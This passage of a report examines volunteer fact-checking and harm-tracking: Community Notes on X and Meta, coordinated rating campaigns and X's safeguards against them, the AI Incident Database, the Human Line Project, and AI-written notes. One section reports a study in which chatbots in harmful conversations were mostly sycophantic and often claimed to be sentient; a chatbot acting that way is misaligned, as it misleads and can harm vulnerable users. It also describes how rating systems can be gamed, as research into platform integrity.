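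Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that X chooses how much agreement a note needs before it appears. X could lower that threshold to show more notes about elections, but it would then also show more notes that only one side accepts.

### Smaller languages and specialist subjects

More notes relate to the United States than to any other country, followed by Japan, the United Kingdom, Brazil and France. Within the European Union, the number of contributors in each country closely tracks the number of active X users, so people in small countries don't seem less willing to help. But X's scoring model ignores any note with fewer than five ratings, whatever its language, so a small pool of raters has to meet the same minimum as a large one, with ratings from both political camps. Even across all languages, 16.9% of notes get fewer than five ratings.

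There is little direct evidence about small languages. In *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), one fact-checker in Southeast Asia reported rarely coming across notes on X. The paper also cites research that found large differences in participation between regions and languages. AFP's US bureau and ISD both concentrated on American or English-language material, so their figures may well overstate the system's performance elsewhere.

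The notes that do appear on specialist subjects can be very good. ISD cites a study that found 97% of notes about vaccines accurate. However, volunteers often rely on the work of paid investigators. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* found a link to a professional fact-check in at least 5% of English-language notes, including 7% of those rated helpful and 1% of those rated unhelpful. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found such links in 3.5% of notes across all languages. An earlier study found them in 1.2%, possibly because it used a shorter list of fact-checkers and counted newspapers' fact-checking desks as ordinary news.

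These figures all understate how much volunteers depend on paid work, because a volunteer may read a fact-check but link to the official document it relied on. At least 25.9% of notes also cite an established news outlet, whose reporters generally have salaries too.

Volunteers cite fact-checkers most on health, science and scams, and on claims tied to a wider conspiracy theory. Such claims are hard to answer in a short note without someone else's research. The citations seem to help, since 21.3% of American notes with a fact-checking source reached "helpful" status, well above the average. That may be partly because fact-checkers pick claims they can clearly disprove.

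Partnerships with platforms help fund fact-checking organisations, so when Meta dropped its American fact-checkers, it put at risk some of the work its volunteers draw on. Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed 29 fact-checkers about the change. One called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented", and many of the others largely agreed. They thought volunteers were well suited to quick corrections and low-stakes claims, but that complex or contentious claims needed experts. Some fact-checkers also watch Community Notes for early signs of what is spreading, so volunteers help them too.

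Fact-checkers have an interest in concluding that volunteers can't replace them, but evidence from people with less at stake fits their view. Volunteers often cite professional work, and notes rarely appear on election claims.

### Harm that has no bystanders

A fan can report a deepfake on X because the post is public. The sexualised pictures that Grok generated on X in January 2026 were unusually easy to count for the same reason. WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs and Saris* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted more than 7,700 an hour shortly before X limited the feature. No one outside the company could count the pictures that people made in Grok's private chat and separate app.

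Even among the public pictures, some got less attention than others. Users also told Grok to remove Muslim women's headscarves, and the results were often not explicit enough to break rules against sexual images. Experts told WIRED that deepfakes of women of colour have drawn less attention and research than those of white women such as Taylor Swift.

Harm in a conversation between one person and a chatbot may have no witness. Someone who has come to believe that a chatbot is conscious, or that it has helped them make a great discovery, has no reason to report it. Relatives may notice a change in behaviour without seeing the messages. The developer, however, can examine the conversations. Stephen (2026) quotes a Sky News description of a study in which Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found rare but concerning cases of "reality distortion".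 Volunteers could not do such a study without the company's data.

### The Human Line Project

Some people harmed in these conversations have begun collecting cases themselves. Etienne Brisson started the Human Line Project in March 2025, while a relative of his was in hospital. The Logic reports that the project has about 15 employees and volunteers, so it isn't entirely unpaid. Its support group had around 200 members by January 2026, and at least two of the moderators had experienced delusions themselves, according to Michigan Public (2026).

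The project runs a chat server where members are available at all hours, holds four video meetings a week, collects people's stories and works with lawyers who are suing AI companies. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, the project vets new members because hostile visitors disrupted the early groups.

The Human Line Project's greatest contribution to research may be its chat logs, which can show patterns that a newspaper interview with a victim would be unlikely to reveal. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Some of the logs came through the project, which removed identifying details first. The team used an AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs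 of sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations also tended to run much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or a close bond.

Researchers can't tell from the logs how common such harm is, or whether the chatbot caused it. Everyone in the study was willing to hand over very private messages, and either had decided that something had gone wrong or had a relative who thought so. People who still believe the chatbot are unlikely to join a support group. Moore and colleagues also left out logs with no sign of delusion, so they couldn't compare harmful conversations with ordinary ones. They excluded another eight logs because they were in languages other than English.

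Hospital records can be used to estimate the rate of chatbot-linked psychosis among patients because, unlike in a support group, the total number of patients is known. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a study of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them, or about one in 7,700, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. In 64% of those cases, the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms. The true number may be higher, since cases could go unrecorded if clinicians didn't ask about chatbots, and the study doesn't include people who never sought treatment.

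### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database collects a much wider range of harms, from fatal car crashes to voice-cloning scams. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, launched it as an open-source project. Anyone can submit a news article or other public document, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) excludes harms that would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Near misses count if something outside the system prevented the harm, as when a bank employee stops a transfer to a scammer.

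By May 2026 the database had collected 6,173 reports, according to McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). The number of incidents is smaller, because several reports often describe the same event. The records are allegations, which the editors don't try to prove or disprove. They are good evidence that a type of failure has been publicly reported, but not of how often it happens. Developers can use them to look for past failures of similar products before releasing their own.

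*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains why some harms go unrecorded by describing a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm and recognise that AI was involved, then a report has to reach the database and fit its definition of an incident. Because the losses multiply, a modest disadvantage at each step can produce a large gap in the database. Suppose half of all harms to one group get through each of these four steps, but only 30% of harms to another group do. About 6% of the first group's harms would be recorded, compared with 0.8% of the second's. If both groups suffered the same number of harms, the database would show nearly eight times as many for the first group.

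The harms that enter the database tend to be sudden, dramatic and reported in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 incidents involving children from this database and two similar ones, warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. Every account came from a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none from a child. Similarly, a delusion that develops over months in a private chat usually enters the database only if it leads to a lawsuit or a news story.

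Changes in the number of reported incidents are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tried to build an index of AI incidents for insurers, notes that public interest in AI leads to more reports even if the systems are no more dangerous. Journalists may also stop covering individual failures as AI becomes routine, and the authors suspect that this effect is now much larger than the first. Money is another constraint. After eight years of collecting incidents, the project was still setting out its funding needs in *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026).

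McGregor himself doesn't think volunteers can supply the missing statistics. In Basu's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor points to aviation, where the government records accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile. For chatbots, the equivalent measure would be safety per conversation, but only the companies know how many conversations there are. Moore and colleagues want the companies to share anonymised records of harmful conversations with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

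## Who can capture a volunteer system?

Outside groups, a few very active members and the company that owns the platform can each capture a volunteer system, or gain control over what it does. The best-documented attempts come from outside groups, but the owner has by far the most power. Most of the evidence comes from Community Notes on X, where outsiders can search the public ratings for suspicious patterns.

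### Five accounts in the 2024 UK election

During the 2024 UK election, five X accounts worked together to remove Community Notes from 84 posts by then-Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. Indicator found that the five accounts rated down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. They also regularly argued in notes of their own that a post needed no correction, sometimes with identical wording. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election.

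It isn't clear who ran the accounts. They could have belonged to five enthusiastic supporters, one person or somebody working for the party. X and the press offices of the Conservative and Labour parties hadn't answered Indicator's questions by the time it published. The Conservatives did have more notes to oppose. Best for Britain, a campaign group, counted 73 posts from the government's accounts that had notes, and 15 from the opposition's.

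The group's effect is also uncertain. Notes on the 84 posts lost their "helpful" status more often than usual, but the usual rate is already high. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that had appeared by June 2024 and found that 30.2% later disappeared. Notes on political posts and on posts by influential users were more likely to disappear, and many of Sunak's posts fit both categories. Some of the notes would therefore have disappeared without any campaign. Indicator adds that the group sometimes failed and that its objections weren't always wrong.

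The notes in Chuai and colleagues' data received an average of about 183 ratings, so five votes would be less than 3% of the total. A group that small could probably change the outcome only for notes already close to the threshold, though British notes may have had fewer ratings than average.

Ordinary partisans can have the same effect as an organised group. Once a note appeared, it drew more support from people who usually agreed with its writer and more opposing votes from people who usually disagreed. Chuai and colleagues estimate that these opposing votes contributed substantially to the disappearances. Some of the voters may have been following instructions, but it is impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether they reflect a campaign or many people who independently disliked the same note.

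### Cases from other political sides

Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, *‘Block Community Notes We Don’t Like’*, an article in the conservative outlet The Federalist, accused Kamala Harris's campaign of manipulating Community Notes. The Federalist based the article on messages from a Discord server for the campaign's volunteers. In one message, an employee of the Democratic National Committee urged volunteers to vote down a note on a Harris campaign post. The note accused the campaign of taking a remark by Donald Trump out of context.

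The Daily Dot's *Harris-Walz Discord locked down after user leaks chats* partly confirms the story from outside the conservative press. The campaign's website did advertise the server, which stopped admitting new members after the accusations. But the Daily Dot's account of the messages relies on the same leak, and the campaign had not commented publicly.

The absence of a visible note, which the Daily Dot took as a sign that the volunteers had succeeded, is weak evidence because more than nine in ten notes never appear anyway. The Federalist called the attempts on X "largely ineffective" and described a volunteer complaining about the system's protections against bias. Compared with the British case, there is better evidence of who organised the voting but weaker evidence that it worked.

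Some campaigns protect the organisers' own posts. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) found at least 20 further cases in which two Telegram channels, including the one with more than 160,000 subscribers, asked followers to vote down notes on the channels' X posts.

In India, a misleading post accused the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi of calling all Hindus violent. Some contributors argued that the post needed no note, and it still had no visible correction nine days later, according to Indicator. Their objections may have been an organised campaign or ordinary disagreement. DiResta likewise reports no organiser behind the votes that blocked the Los Angeles election notes.

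### How many dishonest raters would it take?

Researchers can't tell from real ratings who voted in bad faith, so Truong and colleagues simulated the ratings. They created 20,000 notes, each with a known level of helpfulness, and 10,750 raters, with about 1.84 million ratings spread as unevenly as on X. They then made some raters dishonest at random. These raters rated notes normally if the notes weren't good enough to appear, but rated good notes as if they were unhelpful. The team ran X's published code on the ratings and counted how many good notes it failed to show.

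In one version, the dishonest raters voted only against notes that leaned towards one side. The damage became visible when they made up about 5% of all raters. At about 20%, none of the helpful notes on the targeted side appeared, while notes on the other side were practically unaffected. The share of dishonest raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarised the raters were and whose notes they chose to rate.

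Dishonest raters who voted against every good note stopped all good notes from appearing once they made up only about 12% of raters, even without coordinating. X's code excludes people whose ratings too often differ from the final verdict, and this worked well while the dishonest raters were few. Above 12%, they had enough votes to change the verdicts, so the filter no longer excluded them.

The X data that the team used as its model included about 1.15 million raters. Five percent would be about 58,000 people, and 20% about 231,000, which is more than most campaigns could recruit. But these figures are for suppressing one side's notes across the whole platform. A group that cares about 84 posts needs a large enough share of only the people who rate notes on those posts.

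The simulation's assumptions could bias the result in either direction. The dishonest raters could always recognise a helpful note, and in the main results they always voted against it, which real people would find difficult. But they were no more active than anyone else, whereas a real group would probably rate far more notes than the average volunteer. The simulation also used X's basic rule for displaying a note, while the live system has further checks.

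### X's safeguards

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) is a later study of manipulation that X's Community Notes team helped write. It mainly concerns the danger that a group could get a poor note published by making it look as if both camps agreed. This is the opposite of the danger Truong and colleagues described, and the study isn't a reply to them. Using real notes from January 2025, the researchers estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have lifted up to 10.7% of notes in the lower-scoring half above the display threshold. None of the notes with scores low enough to count as "not helpful" could have been lifted this way.

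These figures are for the basic scoring formula, without X's other defences. X looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways, and can discard their ratings. It recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and notes that then score too low need more ratings. A note also needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side.

X added another check as a result of the study. It now calculates a second score from only the ratings it requested from contributors, and blocks a note if the two scores differ too much. An organised group that picks which notes to rate still can't choose whom X asks. Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note's score costs about $30 without this check, and that asking a random 1% of raters would raise that a hundredfold. A government or a political party could still afford $3,000, though X's other checks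 would make repeated attempts harder.

Most of these safeguards add a condition that a note must meet before it appears. They make it harder to publish a bad note, but they can't get a good one published after a group has voted it down, which was the problem in the British and Telegram cases. Discarding suspicious ratings could help with both problems.

### A small number of very active raters

A few people can also have a lot of influence without coordinating or breaking any rule. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people from January 2021 to December 2025. About 20% of the raters submitted 80% of the ratings. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person does everything, was 0.78. It rose quickly between 2021 and 2022, then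 stayed at about 0.8.

The most active raters also had stronger political leanings. The estimates of leaning come from about 18 million ratings of notes on posts by Democratic and Republican accounts. A rater who approved of corrections to one party's posts and rejected corrections to the other's scored near one end of the scale. Raters as a whole leaned very slightly towards the Democrats, but the most active tenth fell into two clearly separate groups, with more people on the Republican side.

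This measure can't distinguish bias from good judgement. Someone who rated only accurate corrections of one party's false posts would look extremely partisan even if every rating was right. But active raters returned to the same authors much more often than chance would predict, which suggests that many had particular targets in mind.

To measure the influence of the most active raters, Nudo and colleagues removed their ratings and reran X's code. Without the top ten, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) no longer qualified for display. When the team removed 10,000 raters, about 0.8% of the total (the paper mistakenly gives a much smaller percentage), the overlap with the original list of notes rated "not helpful" fell to 69%.

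Removing ten people from the system made 4,587 notes disappear, but this doesn't show that the ten had captured it. The notes disappeared because they no longer had enough agreement, so the ten had been helping corrections to appear. Removing them also removed a huge number of ratings, and a fairer test would compare this with removing the same number of ratings at random. The experiment also reopened old notes, whose status X normally locks after two weeks.

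Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how much each person can rate, or giving the most active people's votes less weight. Either change would reduce their influence, but a strict limit would also mean fewer ratings, and many good notes already seem to stay hidden because they get too few.

### When concentration is just expertise

Indicator linked the most active Community Notes account to Web3 Antivirus, a cybersecurity start-up that used an automated process to publish notes on posts promoting cryptocurrency scams. Its founder, Alex Dulub, told Indicator that the company wanted to help users and make up for "the limited responsiveness of X's support and technical teams".

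This looks more like expertise than capture. Recognising a crypto scam takes specialist knowledge, few honest people want to defend one, and notes about scams are much more likely than most to appear. A prolific writer also has less power than a prolific rater, because others must still approve each note.

Contributors use pseudonyms, so the people who rated these notes normally couldn't know that a company had written them. A less scrupulous firm could exploit this by writing notes about its competitors and ignoring its own clients. X could reduce this risk by requiring businesses to identify themselves, without limiting how many notes they write.

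Concentration is also normal in other kinds of volunteer work. Six people handle curl's security reports, and a vote among all its users would be unlikely to produce better decisions. Concentration becomes more dangerous when the subject is contested, the active people share an undisclosed interest, and nobody else can overrule them. A political forum with one dominant moderator can meet all three conditions, because its moderators can remove a post without anyone's agreement.

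### False reports as harassment

The reporting tools that fans use against deepfakes can also silence people who have done nothing wrong. A Community Note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other, but anyone can report a post, so a group can send many false complaints about one person and hope that software or a hurried reviewer acts on them.

In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network of accounts in Vietnam that filed false reports against activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government to try to get them removed from the platform. Meta's rules prohibit such coordinated reporting, but the company has to notice the coordination before it can enforce them.

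The 2024 audit of X's reporting forms also illustrates the risk, because all the copyright complaints succeeded even though the women named in them didn't exist. A form that works so reliably for victims may also work for someone who lies about owning a picture. The form's legal statements mainly deter people who expect to be identified.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones, after first warning them. The rule works best against repeat offenders, so it could miss a group of 80 people who each send one false report.

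A stricter rule against group reporting could easily penalize the wrong people. The 80 members of the "taydefenders" chat also reported the same posts at about the same time. The number of reports is therefore weak evidence of whether a post should come down, and somebody still has to look at the post.

### What the owner controls

A company can steer its volunteers without employing them or telling them how to vote. It decides which posts they can work on, how the system counts their votes, which notes they see first and what outsiders can check.

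| | X | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that can receive notes | Any post | Most public posts, but not paid advertisements |
| Scoring rule | X sets it, in published code | Meta sets it, in its own version of X's code |
| Notes that raters see first | Those on recent posts likely to spread widely | Those on recent posts with many views, especially if the notes have high scores |
| What outsiders can check | Code, notes and ratings, after about two days | Mostly totals |
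| When staff can remove a note | If it breaks X's rules | If it breaks Meta's content rules |

Neither company exempts itself from correction. Meta, for example, allows notes on posts by its own executives. But a company can affect far more notes with a small rule change than an outside campaign could. If X raised the threshold for displaying a note from 0.4 to 0.5, many notes on every subject would disappear without X having to remove any of them individually.

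X says its teams cannot edit notes. A copy of its contributor guide adds that X doesn't "write, rate or moderate notes" unless they break its rules, though an AI tool run by X now drafts some of them. These promises are more credible because outsiders can rerun the code on the published data and look for notes whose status doesn't match their ratings. It is much harder to check whether X has changed which notes it asks people to rate.

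Elon Musk challenged this independence in February 2025, after notes contradicted a claim he had repeated, that only 4% of Ukrainians approved of President Zelensky. Columbia Journalism Review reports that notes temporarily corrected some of Musk's own posts. The Star's *Elon Musk vows to ‘fix’ X feature over Ukraine and Zelenskyy* (2025) quotes his response that he was "[w]orking to fix this". He said, without giving evidence, that governments and "legacy media" were increasingly gaming the system. X deserves credit for allowing notes on its owner's posts, but he had the power to change the rules that allowed them.

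Openness also helps people who want to manipulate the system, because they can study the same code and ratings. Selvam and colleagues accept this risk, since hiding the data would also prevent outsiders from finding weaknesses. They used the data themselves to develop the new safeguard.

Meta's volunteers have much less protection of this kind. Meta told the Oversight Board that it doesn't consider a post's subject when deciding which notes to show raters first, and that it had not detected any gaming. The Board couldn't verify either statement because Meta had given it only confidential, overall figures. The Board doubted that Meta's safeguards were adequate, citing Truong and colleagues' simulation. It also noted that opponents have two weeks to vote a note down after it appears.

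In March 2026, the Board advised Meta to keep notes out of countries with a history of large disinformation networks until data showed the safeguards worked. It also asked for a report every six months on how Meta chooses countries. In its *Community Notes PAO*, Meta agreed to implement the reporting recommendation "in part", promising updates but not committing to the six-month schedule.

Meta can also change who votes. In 2025 it tested letting any user rate a note, instead of only approved contributors, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. This may make ratings more representative, but it could also make it easier for large groups to vote together.

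The choice of scoring model is another form of control. X's model represents disagreement along a single line, usually left against right. The Oversight Board warns that rival groups may share a prejudice against a minority and agree on a note that harms it. The model would count that agreement as a sign of quality. A group of South Asian organisations gave the Board some evidence of majorities dominating notes in India, though the Board wasn't sure how common the problem is. Experts told the Board that a model could account for several divisions at once, but Selvam and colleagues warn that extra dimensions might instead pick up differences such as writing style or humour.

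Owners have even more direct control over other volunteers. Reddit could replace moderators who joined the 2023 protest. A bounty programme can declare a type of flaw out of scope and refuse to pay for it. The organisers of a red-teaming contest choose what volunteers may attack, so a company that mainly wants good publicity can ask for tests it expects to pass.

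## Can AI do the volunteers' work?

AI can already do much of the writing on Community Notes, but human volunteers' ratings still determine which notes appear. In June 2026, an AI writer run by X produced 52% of the notes that the public saw.

### How X admits an AI writer

X opened Community Notes to automated writers in 2025 and admitted the first one that September. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They all work on Community Notes for SpaceXAI, which runs the programme, so the paper is an insider account.

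A developer first registers an X account that isn't already a contributor. The AI then writes practice notes, which volunteers don't rate, and X's software checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. A small language model, trained on past notes and ratings, also predicts whether raters would find each note helpful, and a writer with too many low scores fails. Of the 65 accounts that started this test, 32 later published notes. Of the other 33, five failed the prediction check, and the rest either never finished the test or passed but never published any notes.

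Once admitted, an AI writer has a daily quota that depends on its "hit rate", which is the number of its recent notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all its recent notes. A writer whose last 100 notes included 18 rated helpful, three rated unhelpful and 79 without a verdict would have a hit rate of 15%, which allows 200 notes a day. A rate of 10% allows 50, and a rate of 20% allows the maximum of 500. X also limits how fast a writer can increase its output, and cuts it to two notes a day if eight of its last ten verdicts were unhelpful.

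Most volunteers could not meet these standards. Among human notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% were helpful and 9.0% were unhelpful, which gives a hit rate (helpful minus unhelpful) of 1.4%. Under the AI formula, a writer with that record could publish only five notes a day.

AI writers must choose from lists of posts that X gives them, while people can pick any post. Users flag the posts on these lists by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot something like "@grok is this true?" New writers get a list of about 430 posts a day that several people have flagged. Successful ones can work from a list of about 24,000, many with only a single hint that something is wrong. Posts on the longer list are also newer, with a median age of about three hours, compared with ten on the shorter one.

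After that, an AI note goes through the same rating process as a human one, with a label that identifies it as AI-generated.

### How large is the AI share?

Estimates of the share of Community Notes written by AI range from 7.4% to more than half. These estimates are compatible because some count every note submitted and others only those displayed, and because AI output grew quickly. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. AI accounts submitted 93 notes in September and 8,109 in February. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote half of all displayed notes in the first three weeks of May.

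| Period | Notes counted | Writers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | Submitted | All AI accounts | 7.4% | R Street Institute |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | Displayed | All AI accounts | 13.9% | R Street Institute |
| 1–23 March 2026 | Submitted | All AI accounts | 12.7% | R Street Institute |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Displayed | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
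| 2–29 June 2026 | Submitted | X's own AI writer | 41% | Miller and colleagues |
| 2–29 June 2026 | Displayed | X's own AI writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |

R Street expected AI to write 10% to 20% of all notes by mid-2026. X's AI writer alone was submitting at least twice that share in June. The most likely reason is that X expanded its writer in the spring, though the published figures don't show when.

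### Are AI notes better than human ones?

In R Street's data, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes, but these rates aren't directly comparable because the two groups did different work. People used about 18% of their notes to argue that a post needed no correction. X never displays such notes, and AI writers can't submit them. Without them, the human rate is about 10.8%. AI writers also work only on posts that somebody has already flagged, while people sometimes write notes on posts that hardly anyone will see or rate.

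Li and Bakker (2026) ran a fairer test in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* by comparing AI and human notes on the same set of posts. They built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. The comparison covered 1,614 AI notes and 1,332 human notes. Of the human notes, 18.02% appeared on X, compared with 13.07% of the AI notes.

But the AI notes were at a disadvantage. X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came earlier. The median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note, and X's scoring system keeps scores low for notes with few ratings.

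The individual ratings favoured the AI notes. Raters near the political centre scored them about ten percentage points higher than human ones. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes, especially on the right. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time and preferred the AI note in 54.4% of the remaining cases. Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored slightly higher, but the difference in how many AI and human notes would have appeared was too small to rule out chance.

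AI notes are therefore probably a little better than the average human note on the same post, and much of the gap in R Street's figures comes from the choice of posts. AI compares less well with the best volunteers. On an early leaderboard published by Indicator, the top AI account had 174 helpful notes from 1,143 attempts, a success rate of 15%, while the top human had 105 from 443, a rate of 24%.

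Raters' most distinctive complaint about AI notes is that the post didn't need one. In Li and Bakker's trial, this made up 36.6% of the objections to AI notes on a typical post, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Often the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. R Street cites a note that correctly stated that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, when the post was about what people had discussed there. Nathan Young had a similar problem with the project he describes in *World's First AI Community Note*. His first version produced too many poor notes, and it improved after he strengthened its filter for satire and rhetorical questions.

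A wrong note can also do harm without being published. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note falsely claiming that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved it, but contributors could see the draft, and people shared it as evidence that the broadcaster had lied. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that screenshots spread and that Senator Ted Cruz used them in a post, since deleted.

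### X as the largest note writer

In October, DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Miller and colleagues confirm that X's system, the Community Writer, operates several accounts. In May 2026, Indicator had described the people behind the leading AI accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. R Street had similarly assumed that most of the productive AI writers belonged to small operators, and used this to argue against state laws that might burden them.

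The Community Writer first predicts which flagged posts are likely to get a displayed note. Two versions of Grok research those posts and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that seem unnecessary or badly sourced. After submission, the system checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note that is doing badly after only three ratings.

Deleting weak notes early saves volunteers' time. In June the AI writer produced 52% of displayed notes while using 22% of all ratings, so it got nearly four times as many displayed notes per rating as everyone else combined. In its earlier data, R Street found that AI writers needed 304 ratings per displayed note, compared with 908 for people.

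Some of this efficiency comes from avoiding difficult posts. The writer's first filter discards most of the longest list, including about a quarter of the posts on it that had a displayed note by a human writer. A system designed to get notes displayed gains little from attempting corrections that one political camp will reject, so it could make Community Notes much more productive without improving coverage of the most divisive claims. In R Street's data, AI notes on political subjects appeared more often than human ones, at 15.8% compared with 5.7%, but as in the overall comparison, the AI writers and the people were choosing from different posts.

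X's double role also raises a question of independence. X sets the admission test, the quotas and the display rule, and it now writes more of the displayed notes than all other contributors combined. It had assured contributors in its guide that it did not write notes.

Miller and colleagues answer that the Community Writer gets no special access. It takes the same test as other AI writers, works from the same lists and depends on the same volunteer raters. X has also published the Community Writer's code and a list of its accounts, so outsiders can check how raters treat its notes. These safeguards help, but they don't put other developers on an equal footing, because X's terms prohibit using its content to train or fine-tune a foundation model, while one of the two Grok models in the Community Writer has had extra training on Community Notes data.

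If X switched its writer off, about half of the displayed notes would stop coming, though volunteers would presumably write some of them instead.

### What it takes to build an independent writer

DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, built an AI writer to correct false claims about the 2026 midterms. It looks for note requests about American elections, searches for evidence, and uses several models to draft corrections and check one another's work. She still approves each note before volunteers see it because the system is "sometimes a bit janky".

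Finding the evidence was harder than she expected. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and so do social platforms. An election official may explain an incident on Facebook, where anyone can read it, but her system can't retrieve the information until a journalist or fact-checker publishes it elsewhere. For a new rumour, there may be no published evidence yet, because somebody has to find out what happened and the officials who know are busy running the election.

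Automation doesn't necessarily end unpaid work on Community Notes, since an independent builder of an AI note writer can spend money as well as time on it. DiResta could get access to posts on X by paying for it or for Grok, and describes the work as "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post". Li and Bakker's budget for AI models determined how many notes their trial could include. Poynter's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, a public page that follows one AI note writer, includes a request for donations because "tokens are expensive" (tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge).

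Her other difficulty, which human writers already had, was that an accurate and neutrally worded note may still not appear. This happened with the notes on false claims that the Los Angeles vote count was rigged.

### Are volunteers writing less because of AI?

Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as adding to human work. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025, when the first AI writer joined, and September 2026. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. R Street's figures support this description, since people kept submitting about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew.

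This is good evidence that AI increased the total, but weaker evidence that it displaced nobody. On posts where X's AI writer and someone else both proposed notes that stayed up, the AI proposed its note first 60% of the time. A volunteer who sees a good AI note has little reason to write another, so some posts with only AI notes might otherwise have received a human note later. R Street's data also end in March, before AI wrote half of the displayed notes.

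Fewer human notes seem to appear now, even though the total rose by 86%. For every 100 notes displayed a day in September 2025, there were 186 a year later. If X's AI writer still had its June share of 52%, people wrote at most 89 of those 186, since other AI writers produced some of the rest. The number of displayed human notes would then have fallen by at least 11%. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two months, and it doesn't show whether people were writing less or raters were choosing the AI's notes instead.

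The other possible cause is Grok's public replies. Since March 2025, anyone on X has been able to tag the chatbot under a post and ask whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Asking Grok takes a few seconds, while a request for a note may not produce one.

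Zhou and Hou tested whether this drew people away from Community Notes. According to Indicator, they used the three months before Grok's arrival to project how the programme would have developed without it. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection in the three months after it arrived. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes. They suspect that AI replaces notes more than it complements them, but say their data don't establish the cause.

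The timing fits, but a trendline can't separate Grok's effect from that of anything else that changed that spring. Three months is a short period to project from, and the next three included the May 2025 fault that stopped notes from appearing and temporarily drove away many contributors. Indicator also reported signs of fatigue among the volunteers, and newer writers were already staying for less time than earlier ones had.

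A comparison group can make a large difference to this kind of study. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* compared forums where people ask factual questions with forums that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. It ruled out a decline of more than 3.4%, although earlier research had found a 25% decline on Stack Overflow. People who ask questions on Reddit may behave differently from people who write notes on X, but the result is a reason not to assume that a chatbot drives people away from every volunteer community that does similar work. Community Notes has no obvious comparison group, because Grok became available across X at once.

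Evidence from individual posts gives little support to the idea that Grok replaces notes. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first three months on X. Whether someone had asked Grok about a post did not predict later note activity on it. About 77% of the users had called on Grok only once, and its answers usually reached few people besides the person who asked. These findings make it less likely that volunteers saw a Grok reply and decided a note was unnecessary, but they don't rule out that volunteers lost interest in the programme as a whole.

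Grok also answers questions about many posts that volunteers never write notes on. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about and found that 84.4% had no note of any kind. About one in 30 had a displayed note. Grok typically replied within a minute, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question.

Grok may therefore well have reduced volunteering in the spring of 2025, but the evidence is too weak to say by how much. The relationship has also changed since then, because AI note writers now see posts selected based partly on questions to Grok.

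### What people still do

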